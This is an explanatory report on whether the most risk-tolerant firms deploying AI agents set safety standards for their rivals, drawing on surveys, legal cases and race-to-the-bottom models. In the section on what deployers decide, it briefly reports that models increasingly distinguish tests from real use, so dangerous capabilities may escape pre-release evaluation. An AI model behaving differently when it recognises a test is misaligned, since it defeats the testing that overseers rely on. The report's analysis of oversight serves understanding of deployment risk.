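# Risk appetite among firms that deploy AI and its effect on safety standards

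## What are risk appetite and a safety standard when a firm deploys AI?

Risk appetite is the amount of risk a firm is willing to accept in pursuit of gain. Some firms that deploy artificial intelligence (AI) let a new system act on its own almost immediately, while others require a person to approve any important action. Precautions take time and money, so a firm that skips them may be able to undercut a more cautious competitor, which may then feel obliged to skip them too.

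That worry has mostly been about the companies that build AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on 272 experts, describes the hazard of "competitive dynamics" as a race among AI developers or state-like actors. But many more firms use AI than build it, and they also compete with one another. The question here is whether the most risk-tolerant of these firms end up setting the level of safety for the rest.

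### The developer, the deployer and the customer

A travel agency that puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about fares and refunds is a deployer, a firm that uses an AI system in its own operations, products or services. It rents the chatbot's language model from a developer, a firm that trains an AI model and supplies it to others. The person asking about a refund is the end customer, who chose neither the model nor the safeguards around it.

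Real supply chains have more links than this. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator IMDA, places platform companies, toolmakers and app developers between the two, and one firm may hold several of these roles. The terms also vary. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, uses "provider" for a category that includes the developer, and "deployer" for anyone using an AI system under their own authority, other than for private use. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call the firm at the end of the chain the "user" and keep "deployer" for the firms in the middle.

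A firm that deploys a chatbot can be liable for the wrong information it gives customers, as a small Canadian case shows. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to its answer, travellers could claim the reduced fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, but according to another page of the website, nobody could claim it after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a member of the Civil Resolution Tribunal called this argument "a remarkable submission", found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. Air Canada never explained what sort of software the chatbot was, so it may not have been AI in the current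 sense. The reasoning would be the same either way, because the airline was responsible for the chatbot as part of its website.

### What the deployer decides

A chatbot that only answers questions can mislead people, but an AI agent can cause damage directly because it takes actions, such as changing files or making payments. Suppose the travel agency now wants an agent that issues refunds and rebooks flights. The agency will have to make some of the safety choices itself, because the developer will not make them all.

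A firm must first decide which tasks to hand over. Dayos, an automation company described by IMDA, did this for its own IT helpdesk by scoring each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The AI agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes.

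IMDA advises deployers to test whether an agent completes its tasks accurately, follows policy and uses its tools properly before they release it, and then to release it gradually. Deployers still have to judge how much of this is enough, and test results are less reassuring than they once were. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

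Access matters at least as much. An agent that can read bookings but not change them can leak data, but it cannot cancel a booking. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, restricts the agents in its suppliers' software to those suppliers' own systems by default. The travel agency must also decide whether a person has to approve every refund, only refunds above some sum, or none. IMDA recommends human approval for irreversible steps such as payments, but warns that people who supervise a reliable machine come to trust it too much.

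Finally, somebody must be able to switch the agent off and know when to do so. EU law decides part of this for the deployer, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of these systems to assign competent people to oversee them, though deployers can organise that oversight as they like. Deployers must also suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The EU has since postponed these duties, and they would not ordinarily cover a chatbot that quotes fares.

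*Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026), rates an agent on two five-step scales, one for what it is technically able to do and one for what the firm allows it to do. The permission scale runs from a person starting every task by hand to the agent making decisions within policies that people write. Capability limits how much a firm can permit. Within that limit, the firm decides by asking "Is the risk acceptable?", which it answers using its own questionnaire. Two firms can therefore buy the same agent from the same developer and run it at quite different levels of safety.

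A firm's risk appetite and safety standard are distinct from how early or how widely it adopts AI. Dayos retired its old helpdesk software in only 45 days, but still kept a tenth of its requests away from the agent. Deloitte's *CFOs Face Pressure to Deploy AI Quickly* (2026) reports that 93% of the finance chiefs polled have AI in key operations. That figure measures adoption and does not show who approves the payments. Most of the direct evidence on how firms influence each other is also about adoption and investment, and does not by itself show what happens to safety practice.

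### Appetite, belief, exposure and ignorance

The standard definition of risk appetite comes from corporate risk management. NIST's *Risk Appetite*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines it as the types and amount of risk an organisation "is willing to accept in its pursuit of value". NIST took that wording from COSO, which illustrates a high appetite with a company that has a fair idea of what it might lose but still buys natural resources from a volatile country, where a political leader could wipe out the whole investment on a whim.

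Many firms that look bold are unlike that company. In an invented example, five travel agencies are each considering whether to let an AI agent issue refunds without human approval. Each would save the same amount, and each could have a single serious failure during the year, which would cost 1 million dollars in total. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, which gives the expected loss. Here, an agency's risk appetite is the largest expected loss it will accept in return for this saving.

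| Agency | Largest expected loss it accepts | Chance of failure it assumes | Loss it would bear itself | Expected loss as it sees it | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | $50,000 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | Keeps it |
| Birch | $50,000 | 2% | $1,000,000 | $20,000 | Drops it |
| Cedar | $50,000 | 10% | $300,000 | $30,000 | Drops it |
| Elm | $50,000 | Has not thought of it | Has not thought of it | $0 | Drops it |
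| Fir | $150,000 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | Drops it |

Ash, Birch, Cedar and Elm have exactly the same appetite, and only Ash keeps the precaution. Anyone watching from outside would see four daring agencies, when only Fir has an unusual taste for risk. (Expected loss is a crude measure, since few boards would treat a one-in-ten chance of losing a million dollars as equivalent to a certain bill for 100,000. A better measure would give extra weight to the worst case, but the same confusions would arise.)

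Birch differs from Ash in believing that the danger is smaller, and it may be right. If Birch saw good evidence of a 10% failure rate, it would restore the approval step, whereas Fir already accepts that figure and would carry on.

Cedar agrees with Ash about the danger but has less exposure, because it has only 300,000 dollars to lose. The other 700,000 dollars of damage would fall on customers and others. Economists call this an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the firm that causes it. A large company can be in the same position if those it harms have no practical way to make it pay. Moffatt would have borne the cost of the chatbot's mistake if he had not gone to the tribunal.

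Some evidence suggests that companies see their own losses more clearly than other people's. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 incidents of AI-related harm with the risks that the companies involved had declared to US investors before and after each one. The law requires companies to declare a risk if a reasonable investor would think it important. Declarations covered the type of risk in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. In one incident, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and Google's parent company had declared no risk of that kind. The sample mixes developers with deployers, though, and a company may guard against a harm that it never mentions to investors.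 Still, a firm's declarations to investors are evidently a poor guide to the risks it creates.

Elm is simply ignorant, and Reed and colleagues explain how this could happen to a competent firm. Developers know the limitations of their models but not how each customer will use them, while the firm at the end of the chain knows how it uses the model but may never hear about those limitations. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, or may not realise that they have created a risk. The risk may also arise only from the way several suppliers' components interact, in which case nobody can see it until the system is running. The agent may even have a different tolerance for risk from the firm using it, and the firm would have trouble noticing. Responsibility does not always fall on those with the knowledge or control to manage a risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that software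 suppliers have sometimes passed the job of managing risk to end users who lacked the practical means to do it.

Pressure from rivals further complicates the link between risk appetite and safety standards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. Their choices depended on what the opponent had just done and on who was ahead, and those who lagged leaned more towards the unsafe option. Risk preferences alone did not explain the results. The game was about developing AI, not using it, so the results are only suggestive for travel agencies. But if deployers behave similarly, Ash might drop its approval step because it had begun to lose customers by keeping it, even if its risk appetite, beliefs and exposure had not changed.

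### Three meanings of the effective standard

In ordinary speech, a safety standard is a written document. The effective safety standard is the level of precaution firms actually maintain, regardless of the written rules. This can mean the lowest practice in a market, the typical practice, or the practice a court treats as reasonable.

Suppose eleven agencies in one city all require a person to approve refunds above 200 dollars, and then one of them, Fir, drops the requirement. The lowest practice in the market is now no approval at all. The typical practice has not changed, because the other ten agencies still require approval. If "typical" means the median agency, five more would have to follow Fir before it changed. The legal standard has not obviously changed either. A court hearing a complaint against Fir would ask whether Fir took reasonable care, and Fir's own practice does not settle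 that. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal reached its finding without comparing Air Canada's chatbot with any other airline's.

It is therefore almost true by definition that the boldest firms set the lowest level of precaution in the trade, though the agency with the fewest precautions might instead be one like Elm or Cedar. A low minimum can still do harm, especially to Fir's customers, but it does not show that Fir has influenced other firms. That influence would show up in the precautions a typical firm takes. If typical precautions fell, judges might treat the trade's new habits as a guide to what is reasonable, or they might keep the old standard and find most of the trade negligent.

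### The claim and its rivals

The claim examined here is that the firms most willing to take risks in deploying AI set the typical level of precaution, because competition leads more cautious firms to copy them. If this goes far enough, it becomes a race to the bottom, in which each firm cuts precautions to keep up with its rivals and all end up with fewer than they would have chosen together.

Others may also set the safety standard. Developers may set it through the settings they ship. According to IMDA, the open-source agent platform OpenClaw launched with limited security controls and permissive defaults. Any deployer that keeps those defaults adopts the platform's standard without choosing it. Large, cautious buyers may also set the standard. If a supplier redesigns its agents to satisfy a customer the size of MSD, which has 75,000 employees, it may well sell the safer version to everyone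 else. Courts may set the standard by making carelessness expensive.

Insurers may also set a safety standard by refusing to cover firms that lack certain safeguards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that if governments required frontier AI companies to insure against catastrophe, insurers would enforce minimum safety measures and probably raise the minimum standard. That argument concerns developers and would need separate support to apply to a firm that deploys AI, such as a travel agency.

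These answers can all be partly true, since a developer might set the lowest level of precaution in a market while a court sets the reasonable level. The claim about bold deployers is true only if a bold firm drops a precaution and its rivals then drop theirs because they are losing business to it. The claim would be false if the rivals dropped theirs because they had learned that the precaution was useless, or because the developer had changed the product for everyone, though the pattern would look much the same from outside.

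## How much do deploying firms differ in the risks they accept?

A risk-tolerant firm can lead its rivals to take fewer precautions only if it already takes fewer than they do. The most reliable figures on how firms differ cover only whether they use AI at all. Surveys of what firms allow their AI to do are more relevant, but they are much smaller, and companies that sell AI services or software funded many of them.

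### How many firms use AI

Most American firms do not yet use AI, according to a government survey of businesses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used it in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Those firms were larger than average and employed 32% of the workforce covered. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the rate was between 50% and 60%.

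The share of firms using AI had risen only slightly by spring, to 19.8% in the survey period ending on 3 May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Of firms with at least 250 employees, 37% used AI, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer. The share was 39.7% in the information sector and about 14% in retail.

Firms that use AI mostly use it narrowly. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of them had it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and that 66% used it only to help people with their tasks. They also found that workers used AI in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it as a business. Some of those workers were at firms that had never formally adopted AI. Much like Elm, the travel agency that had not thought about the risk, these firms have a level of precaution that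 nobody there chose.

### Why other surveys report 70% or more

Surveys of executives give far higher figures. In the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compares the Census Bureau's 18% with a November 2025 survey of senior leaders, in which firms employing 78% of the workforce had adopted AI. A survey by Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia were using it (cited in Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026, *Who Adopts AI?*).

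Part of the gap depends on whether AI use is measured by the share of firms or the share of employees. Allen reports that US firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers. If only those firms used AI, the rate would be 0.9% by the first measure and 56% by the second. The survey samples also differ in firm size, with these large firms supplying about 2% of responses to the Census survey and 27% of responses to the executive survey.

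Allen thinks these differences in sampling and weighting are probably the main cause. They cannot be the only cause, because the Census figure is only 32% even when weighted by employment, which leaves a 46-point gap.

Question wording probably explains some of the remaining difference. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then changed the question to ask about use "in any of its business functions", and the reported rate among manufacturers more than doubled. Allen suggests that respondents may still assume only substantial use counts. The answers also depend on who responds. About a tenth of Census respondents did not know whether their firm used AI. Senior executives are more likely to know, but Allen suggests, without having measured it, that they may also feel some pressure to say yes because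 using AI is now supposed to show that a firm is efficient.

So both figures can be roughly right. About a fifth of American firms use AI in a way they would report to the Census Bureau, and most employees work for a firm whose executives would say that it uses AI. In many of those firms, the use may be minor. Over 90% of the firms in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no material effect from AI on employment or productivity.

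### What firms let their agents do

In these figures, a firm that uses AI to draft advertisements counts the same as one that lets AI send payments. The use of AI agents distinguishes such firms better, and large firms are ahead here too. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) report in *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey, that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above 1 billion dollars were scaling up agents, compared with 22% from smaller ones.

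VentureBeat, a technology news site, has asked its readers and panel members several times how far they let agents change "production", the live systems that customers or staff depend on, without human review. An agent might, for instance, rewrite part of the program that calculates refunds. Many firms run automated tests on such a change, and VentureBeat asks whether passing those tests is enough or whether a person must also approve it.

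*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 32% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents already let some changes through on automated results alone. Another 24% were building systems to allow this within a year, and 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future. The first two groups together made up 56%, down from 75% in July.

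These differences are large and concern a question that matters for safety, but the categories are broad. The 32% allow it only for specific low-risk agents or changes, so a firm that lets an agent correct spelling on a web page could be in the same group as a firm that lets one alter prices. The 56% includes both firms that have dropped the human check and firms that only intend to.

Other surveys find much more caution. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey by the company's own research arm of 60 senior technology executives at American firms with at least $1 billion in revenue. Every wholesaler, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited agents to looking things up. Only 5% of retailers let an agent act at all, and those required human approval. These percentages are consistent with groups of about 20 firms, so the 5% may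 be a single retailer. The article also sometimes reports what firms do and sometimes what they "would grant", so some answers may describe intentions.

The wholesalers used AI for 35 of the 75 tasks in the survey, more than retailers or construction firms did, but none of them let an agent act. Their wide adoption of AI therefore did not indicate a large risk appetite.

How much autonomy firms say they would give AI agents depends heavily on the question. Caylent, a cloud consultancy, asked leaders whether they would let agents make production changes under specific conditions, and RCPmag (2026) reports that 98% would. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, asked what kind of agents firms were using. EY, the accounting and consulting firm, ran an international survey with Oxford Economics and a separate poll of large listed American companies. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected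 AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) describes both.

| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked, in paraphrase | Share saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PYMNTS | 60 technology executives at US firms with revenue of $1 billion or more | Does your firm fully allow AI to act autonomously? | 0% |
| Dynatrace | Firms using AI agents | Do you rely only on fully autonomous agents? | 13% |
| EY and Oxford Economics, in EconoTimes | 1,754 senior leaders in business and government | Can agents start financial transactions? | 21% |
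| VentureBeat, in Plumb | About 118 respondents at organisations that deploy agents | Do you let some production changes through without human review? | 32% |
| EY and Oxford Economics, in EconoTimes | The same 1,754 leaders | Can agents make or approve material business decisions? | 41% |
| EY's US poll, in EconoTimes | Users of agents, from a poll of 202 decision-makers at listed companies with revenue of $1 billion or more | Do some of your systems work without real-time human involvement? | 85% |
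| Caylent, in RCPmag | Enterprise leaders | Would you let agents change production under specific conditions? | 98% |

PYMNTS and EY's American poll both covered firms with at least $1 billion in revenue, but their results were 0% and 85%, respectively. The firms were in different industries, and the questions also differed greatly. For example, a system that sorts invoices overnight works without real-time human involvement, but few people would call it fully autonomous. Caylent's question was hypothetical, and someone could say yes with conditions so strict that no agent would ever meet them.

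Agents have spread so fast that older surveys are a poor guide to current practice. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders in July 2025. The automation company Workato and Amazon Web Services sponsored the survey. Fortune (2025) reports that 43% of respondents trusted agents only with limited or routine operational tasks, while 39% restricted them to supervised uses or non-core processes.

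### The fall between July and August

A drop from 75% to 56% in a month, if real, would mean that many firms had become more cautious while their rivals were free to press ahead, which is the opposite of what we would expect in a race to the bottom.

Differences in who took part are a more likely explanation than chance. The samples were not random, because people chose to take part, and a separate group did so each month. About 118 of the August survey's 140 respondents were at organisations that deploy agents, and a random sample of 118 would have a margin of error of about nine points either way.

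Plumb considers one difference between the two groups, the share of respondents who make the final decision on AI purchases. That share was 44% in July and 53% in August. These decision-makers were more willing than the average respondent to do without human review in both months, so their larger share should have raised the August figure. The proportion of them willing to do without it fell from 88% to 61%. The change in mix therefore doesn't explain the overall fall, though the two groups could still have differed in industry, company size or experience with agents.

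Other answers in the same surveys shifted sharply, probably because different companies were responding. Use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between July and August. A month earlier, according to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, the share of organisations that fully trusted automated evaluation had nearly tripled. Large companies seldom change their tools or opinions that quickly.

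VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) covers its June survey of 157 enterprises. Among all respondents, including those without agents, the share allowing unreviewed changes was 34% in June and 27% in August, a difference small enough to be chance. The share building towards allowing them fell further, from 33% to 20%. If anything changed over the summer, it was mostly what firms planned to do.

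The one-month fall is weak evidence, and it does not show that competition is making firms safer. All three surveys do indicate that organisations using agents disagree about whether automated tests are enough. They have some reason to disagree, since in August 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year.

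### Speed against control

EY's survey *C-suites Prioritize AI Trust and Data Control Over Deployment Speed* (December 2026) reports that senior American leaders willingly accept higher overheads and slower rollouts to secure their own data, govern autonomous systems and depend less on a single supplier. Securing data and depending less on one supplier protect the firm itself, and a firm could do both and still leave its customers exposed to an agent's mistakes.

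Slower rollouts may also have a cause unrelated to safety. EY's *C-Suites Pivot from AI Adoption to Unlocking Value* (2026), from the previous wave of the same survey in July, found that a majority of leaders were reconsidering their approach because of the cost of running the models. EY (2025) gives a margin of error of four points for each of the earlier waves, but this covers only sampling error, not the possibility that executives describe budget cuts as caution about risk.

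EY had published almost the opposite headline nine months before the December release. *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports a January and February survey of 500 business leaders at American technology companies with at least 5,000 employees. Of these, 85% said their organisation put speed to market first and managed the risks as the technology developed. Only 15% said it prioritised "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment".

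Technology companies may well be bolder than other firms, and some of them are also developers. But the question was also lopsided. Executives at a company that tests its agents carefully for a month before release might reasonably have chosen speed, because that testing is not exhaustive.

In the same poll, half of the executives said their AI governance or ethics leaders could halt a high-priority project on their own authority if it failed the company's safety and ethical standards. Another 42% said halting it would require the board or the chief executive. These companies are all big and in one broad sector, yet they differ on a safeguard that could matter a good deal when an important product fails its tests.

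In May and June 2026, Deloitte asked 200 finance chiefs at North American companies with revenues of at least $1 billion about the biggest challenges to effective AI governance. The most common answer, from 59%, was balancing business pressure to deploy quickly against managing the risks. This shows that finance chiefs face this tension, but not how their firms resolve it. In answer to a separate question, 59% also said it was a good time to take risks. That question is the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring general risk appetite, but it was about business conditions, not AI.

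Executives' confidence in their safeguards is a poor measure of how good those safeguards are. In Deloitte's poll, 96% were somewhat or very confident in their company's AI governance. But when Grant Thornton, another accounting and advisory firm, surveyed nearly 1,000 American business leaders early in 2026, 78% lacked full confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. Both results could hold for the same company, since an executive can be somewhat confident in its governance without being fully confident that it would pass an audit. Harness, which sells tools for releasing software, found that 74% of organisations were confident their tests would catch a serious failure, but only 19% had a gate that automatically blocked every bad release.

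### Is it risk appetite?

Even if the differences in these surveys are real, they could have little to do with risk appetite. Similarly, of the four travel agencies that dropped human approval, only Fir had an unusual risk appetite.

Some firms adopt AI simply because they are able to. Pulito and colleagues matched about 4,200 responses to Danish surveys from 2023 and 2024 with government registers describing each firm in 2022, before the adoption they were studying. Larger firms and those with better digital infrastructure were more likely to use AI. Firms with more university graduates in science and engineering were more likely to use machine learning and related technologies, while firms with more graduates in other subjects were more likely to use generative AI. The study does not show that these characteristics cause adoption, and only about a fifth of the firms approached responded,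 though the researchers used the registers to correct for this. A firm can also have all of these characteristics and be run by very cautious people.

The chief executive's character may also affect how much risk a firm accepts. Researchers cannot easily give chief executives personality tests, so they use public records. A common sign of overconfidence is keeping stock options long after it would have been profitable to cash them in, and a common sign of political ideology is a record of donations to parties. Either could be correlated with early use of AI, but the correlation would be hard to interpret. An overconfident chief executive underestimates the danger, which makes the firm like Birch rather than Fir. Political ideology could affect how an executive sees regulation or labour costs as well as risk. Boards also choose their chief executives, and a board that already wants to expand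 quickly may look for someone bold. Even if bold executives were shown to adopt AI earlier, that would not show whether they remove the human approval step.

A failure ought to make a firm like Birch more careful, but not a firm like Fir. In VentureBeat's July survey, the organisations whose agents had passed tests and then failed customers were the most likely to be taking humans out of the process. These firms may know the danger and accept it, as Fir does. But a firm that runs hundreds of agents will also have more failures than a firm that runs two, and more reason to automate its checks, because people cannot review everything. The survey data are not enough to determine which explanation is right. In the same month, the rise in trust came mainly from firms that had not yet had such a failure, which seems more like Birch.

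Letting an agent act alone does not always mean taking more risk. In the survey by EY and Oxford Economics, 6% of organisations could monitor most or all of their agents, detect errors and recover from them. Of this group, 54% were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, against 33% of the others. EY advises companies on such controls and so has an interest in this result, but it is plausible, because a bank that can reverse a bad payment within seconds has less need for someone to approve it first. More worryingly, agents could start financial transactions at 21% of all the organisations surveyed, and only 65% could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately.

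Failures after launch are just as ambiguous. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* describes a survey of 2,527 decision-makers by Sinch, a communications company, in which 74% had withdrawn or shut down an agent that dealt with customers. Among those with the most mature governance, the figure was 81%. Their agents may have been worse, but it is at least as likely that they noticed problems sooner and were readier to act on them. A firm that has never withdrawn an agent may be very careful or may not be checking for problems.

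### Precautions within one market

Competition can lower precautions only if the firms that accept different levels of risk compete with one another, and none of these surveys shows whether they do.

In VentureBeat's August figures, roughly a third of organisations with agents let some changes through unreviewed, and two-fifths meant to keep human review. These percentages are consistent with every market having the same mixture, so that each cautious bank competes with a bold bank and each cautious retailer with a bold retailer. They are equally consistent with all the software companies having dropped the check and all the banks having kept it. In the second case no firm would have a rival with a different standard, so the boldest firms could not put competitive pressure on more cautious ones to lower their standards.

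PYMNTS comes closest to separating these cases because it reports each trade separately, and firms within each trade looked nearly uniform. But about 20 firms from a whole trade may include few direct rivals, since a wholesaler of medicines, for example, does not compete with a wholesaler of timber.

Measuring the distribution of precautions across firms would take a different kind of study. A researcher would have to pick one market, such as travel agencies selling to customers in the same city, and ask each firm which refunds its AI agent can issue on its own, what data the agent can reach, how the firm tested it and who can switch it off. The researcher would need to check the answers against system records, because confidence and actual controls differed so much in the Harness survey. The researcher would also have to repeat the study with the same firms to see whether the typical agency's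 precautions changed after the least cautious agency dropped its own.

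## When can the boldest firm pull its rivals down to its own standard?

Two firms that compete for the same customers can still keep different standards, because dropping a precaution to match a rival makes accidents more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers who delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. Deployers could lose customers in the same way, and whether they follow a bold rival depends on how that loss compares with the damage they would suffer from an accident.

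### Two agencies

Suppose two travel agencies each use an AI agent to handle refunds. Each can deploy its agent carefully, with a person approving refunds, or fast, with no human approval. If both are careful, each earns $50,000 a month. If only one goes fast, it earns $60,000 because it is cheaper and answers sooner, and its careful rival earns $30,000. If both go fast, neither has an advantage and each earns $50,000 again. An agency that goes fast must then subtract its expected accident cost, the average amount it expects to lose through the agent's mistakes.

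| Expected accident cost | Careful, rival careful | Fast, rival careful | Careful, rival fast | Fast, rival fast | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 55 | 30 | 45 | Always fast |
| 12 | 50 | 48 | 30 | 38 | Same as the rival |
| 15 | 50 | 45 | 30 | 35 | Same as the rival |
| 25 | 50 | 35 | 30 | 25 | Always careful |

Going fast earns an agency an extra 10 against a careful rival and an extra 20 against a fast one, before subtracting accident losses. An agency with an accident loss below 10 therefore always goes fast, and one with a loss above 20 never does. An agency with a loss between 10 and 20 does whatever its rival does.

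When the agency with a cost of 5 meets the one with a cost of 15, the bold agency goes fast and the other follows. The bold agency ends up with 45 and the other with 35, though each would have earned 50 if both had stayed careful. In this race to the bottom, the bolder agency sets the standard for the other.

If the rival has a cost of 25 instead, it keeps its approval step and earns only 30, while the bold agency earns 55. The market then has two standards. The bold agency is better off than when its rival followed, so it has no reason to pull its rival down.

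Raising the bold agency's cost from 5 to 12 changes the result again. If it and the agency with a cost of 15 are both careful, the bold agency earns 50, and it would earn only 48 by going fast alone. If both are fast, they earn 38 and 35 respectively, and either would fall to 30 by becoming careful alone. Both careful and both fast are now stable outcomes, because neither agency can gain by changing only its own choice (economists call this a Nash equilibrium). The outcome depends on what each agency expects the other to do. A believable promise to keep the approval step would be enough to protect that step, but a bold agency with a cost of 5 would be tempted to break the promise.

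The bold agency might resist that temptation if it expected its rival to respond quickly. The 55 would then last only a few days, so the agency would effectively be choosing between 50 and 45. But outsiders cannot easily see whether a person approved a refund, and if the rival takes a year to notice, the bold agency earns higher profits for that year.

A low accident cost does not always come from a large risk appetite, since an agency like Birch or Cedar would also expect to lose little from an accident. A careful rival faces the same pressure in either case.

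That pressure is strong here because the careful agency loses so much when its rival goes fast. If a careful agency still earned 45 against a fast rival, perhaps because many customers preferred to deal with a person, the agency with a cost of 15 would keep its approval step and earn 45 instead of 35. Going fast would then be worth less against a fast rival than against a careful one. The boldest firm can pull its rivals down only if there is strategic complementarity, meaning that one firm's adoption makes adoption more worthwhile for its rivals.

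### Eleven agencies

With more than two firms, a bold firm can lower the typical firm's standard without influencing that firm directly. Suppose eleven agencies compete, and each can go faster by dropping its approval step. Going fast is worth an extra 10, plus 2 for each rival that is already fast, and the agencies' accident costs from doing so are 9, 11, 13 and so on up to 29. The agency with a cost of 9 goes fast first, because it gains 10. That raises the gain for the others to 12, so the agency with a cost of 11 follows. The gain then rises to 14, and the process continues until even the most cautious agency has dropped its approval step.

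If the second agency's accident cost is 13 instead of 11, the boldest agency still goes fast, and the gain from going fast still rises to 12 for the others. But none of them has an accident cost below 12, so they all stay careful. A small change in one agency's cost therefore keeps ten of the eleven agencies careful, including the median one.

The boldest firm therefore matters less than how closely the next few firms resemble it. A survey that found one reckless agency in a city would not show whether the others would follow. Even in the second market, if all eleven agencies were already going fast, none would have reason to slow down, because each would gain 30 by going fast, which is more than any agency's accident cost. A temporary shock, such as a staff shortage that forced several agencies to drop human approval at once, could therefore lower standards permanently.

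### How people respond to a fast rival

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives an idea of how strongly people respond to a rival. In its simulated race, 338 participants moved forward one step when they chose safe development and one and a half steps when they chose unsafe development, which also paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's own chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

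Players' odds of choosing unsafe development were roughly 1.8 times as high after an opponent's unsafe choice. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. The effect of the opponent's choice came from an exploratory analysis after the two planned hypotheses had failed, so it needs to be replicated.

Every player in the game had the same payoffs and bore all of their own risk, so nobody could pull a more cautious competitor down by shifting damage onto outsiders. The participants were also individuals playing a short game, rather than company boards with legal advice. Experiments on whether firms adopt technology because their rivals do are closer to the situation of firms that deploy AI, but they measure adoption rather than how much care firms take.

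### A race between identical firms

The example of the two agencies assumes that both know the accident cost. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines firms that do not know whether their systems are safe but can learn by waiting. These firms are developers choosing when to release a system.

Two identical developers each have a new system that may be unsafe. Each can release it in the first period, or spend that period testing it and decide in the second whether to release it. A safe system earns a monopolist a profit of 1 per period. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe when it is released, and the developer then pays its liability and withdraws the system. Tests never show a safe system to be unsafe, but they miss some unsafe ones. Both developers use similar technology, so if one system is unsafe, the other is more likely to be unsafe too.

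A developer that releases before its rival has a first-mover advantage, meaning extra profit or market share. If its system proves safe, it keeps more than half the market when its rival enters. Choi and colleagues focus on cases in which an untested release would lose money on average in its first period.

The simplest case has perfect tests. If the developers were maximising their joint profit, both would wait, because a test would tell them everything that an early release could. When they compete, each compares two quantities, where λ is the chance that a system is unsafe, L is the liability and k is the first mover's later market share:

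- expected loss from releasing early and alone = λL − (1 − λ)
- gain from being first = (chance that both systems are safe) × (k − ½)

The second formula counts profits in both periods equally. If the gain exceeds the loss, each developer releases early whatever the other does. If the gain is less than the loss but more than half of it, each releases early only if it expects the other to. The threshold falls to half because two early entrants share both the market and the expected loss. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out. Like the agencies with costs of 12 and 15, the developers could both wait or both rush, and both would be better off waiting.

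The following figures use illustrative values in these formulas. Liability equals one period's profit, the first mover keeps 70% of the market, and the correlation between the risks is 0.8, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

| Chance that a system is unsafe | Expected loss from releasing early and alone | Gain from being first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.04 | 0.09 | Both release early |
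| 55% | 0.10 | 0.08 | Both release early or both wait |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.07 | Both wait |

The chances of disaster are this high only because liability is low. If liability were 20 times the profit, an early release would lose money once the chance of disaster passed about 5%.

Developers are more likely to race when their technology is similar, because their risks are then correlated. Being first is valuable only if the rival later arrives with a safe system, and correlation raises the chance that both systems are safe. If the risks in the 55% case were unrelated, the gain would fall from 0.08 to 0.04, less than half the expected loss, and both developers would wait.

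### When firms hesitate too much

When tests are imperfect, competition can also make firms too slow to release their systems. An early release reveals something that testing may miss, and the rival can learn from it without releasing its own system. If the systems are very similar, each developer may prefer to let the other go first. Both may then wait, even though their joint profit would be higher if both released early.

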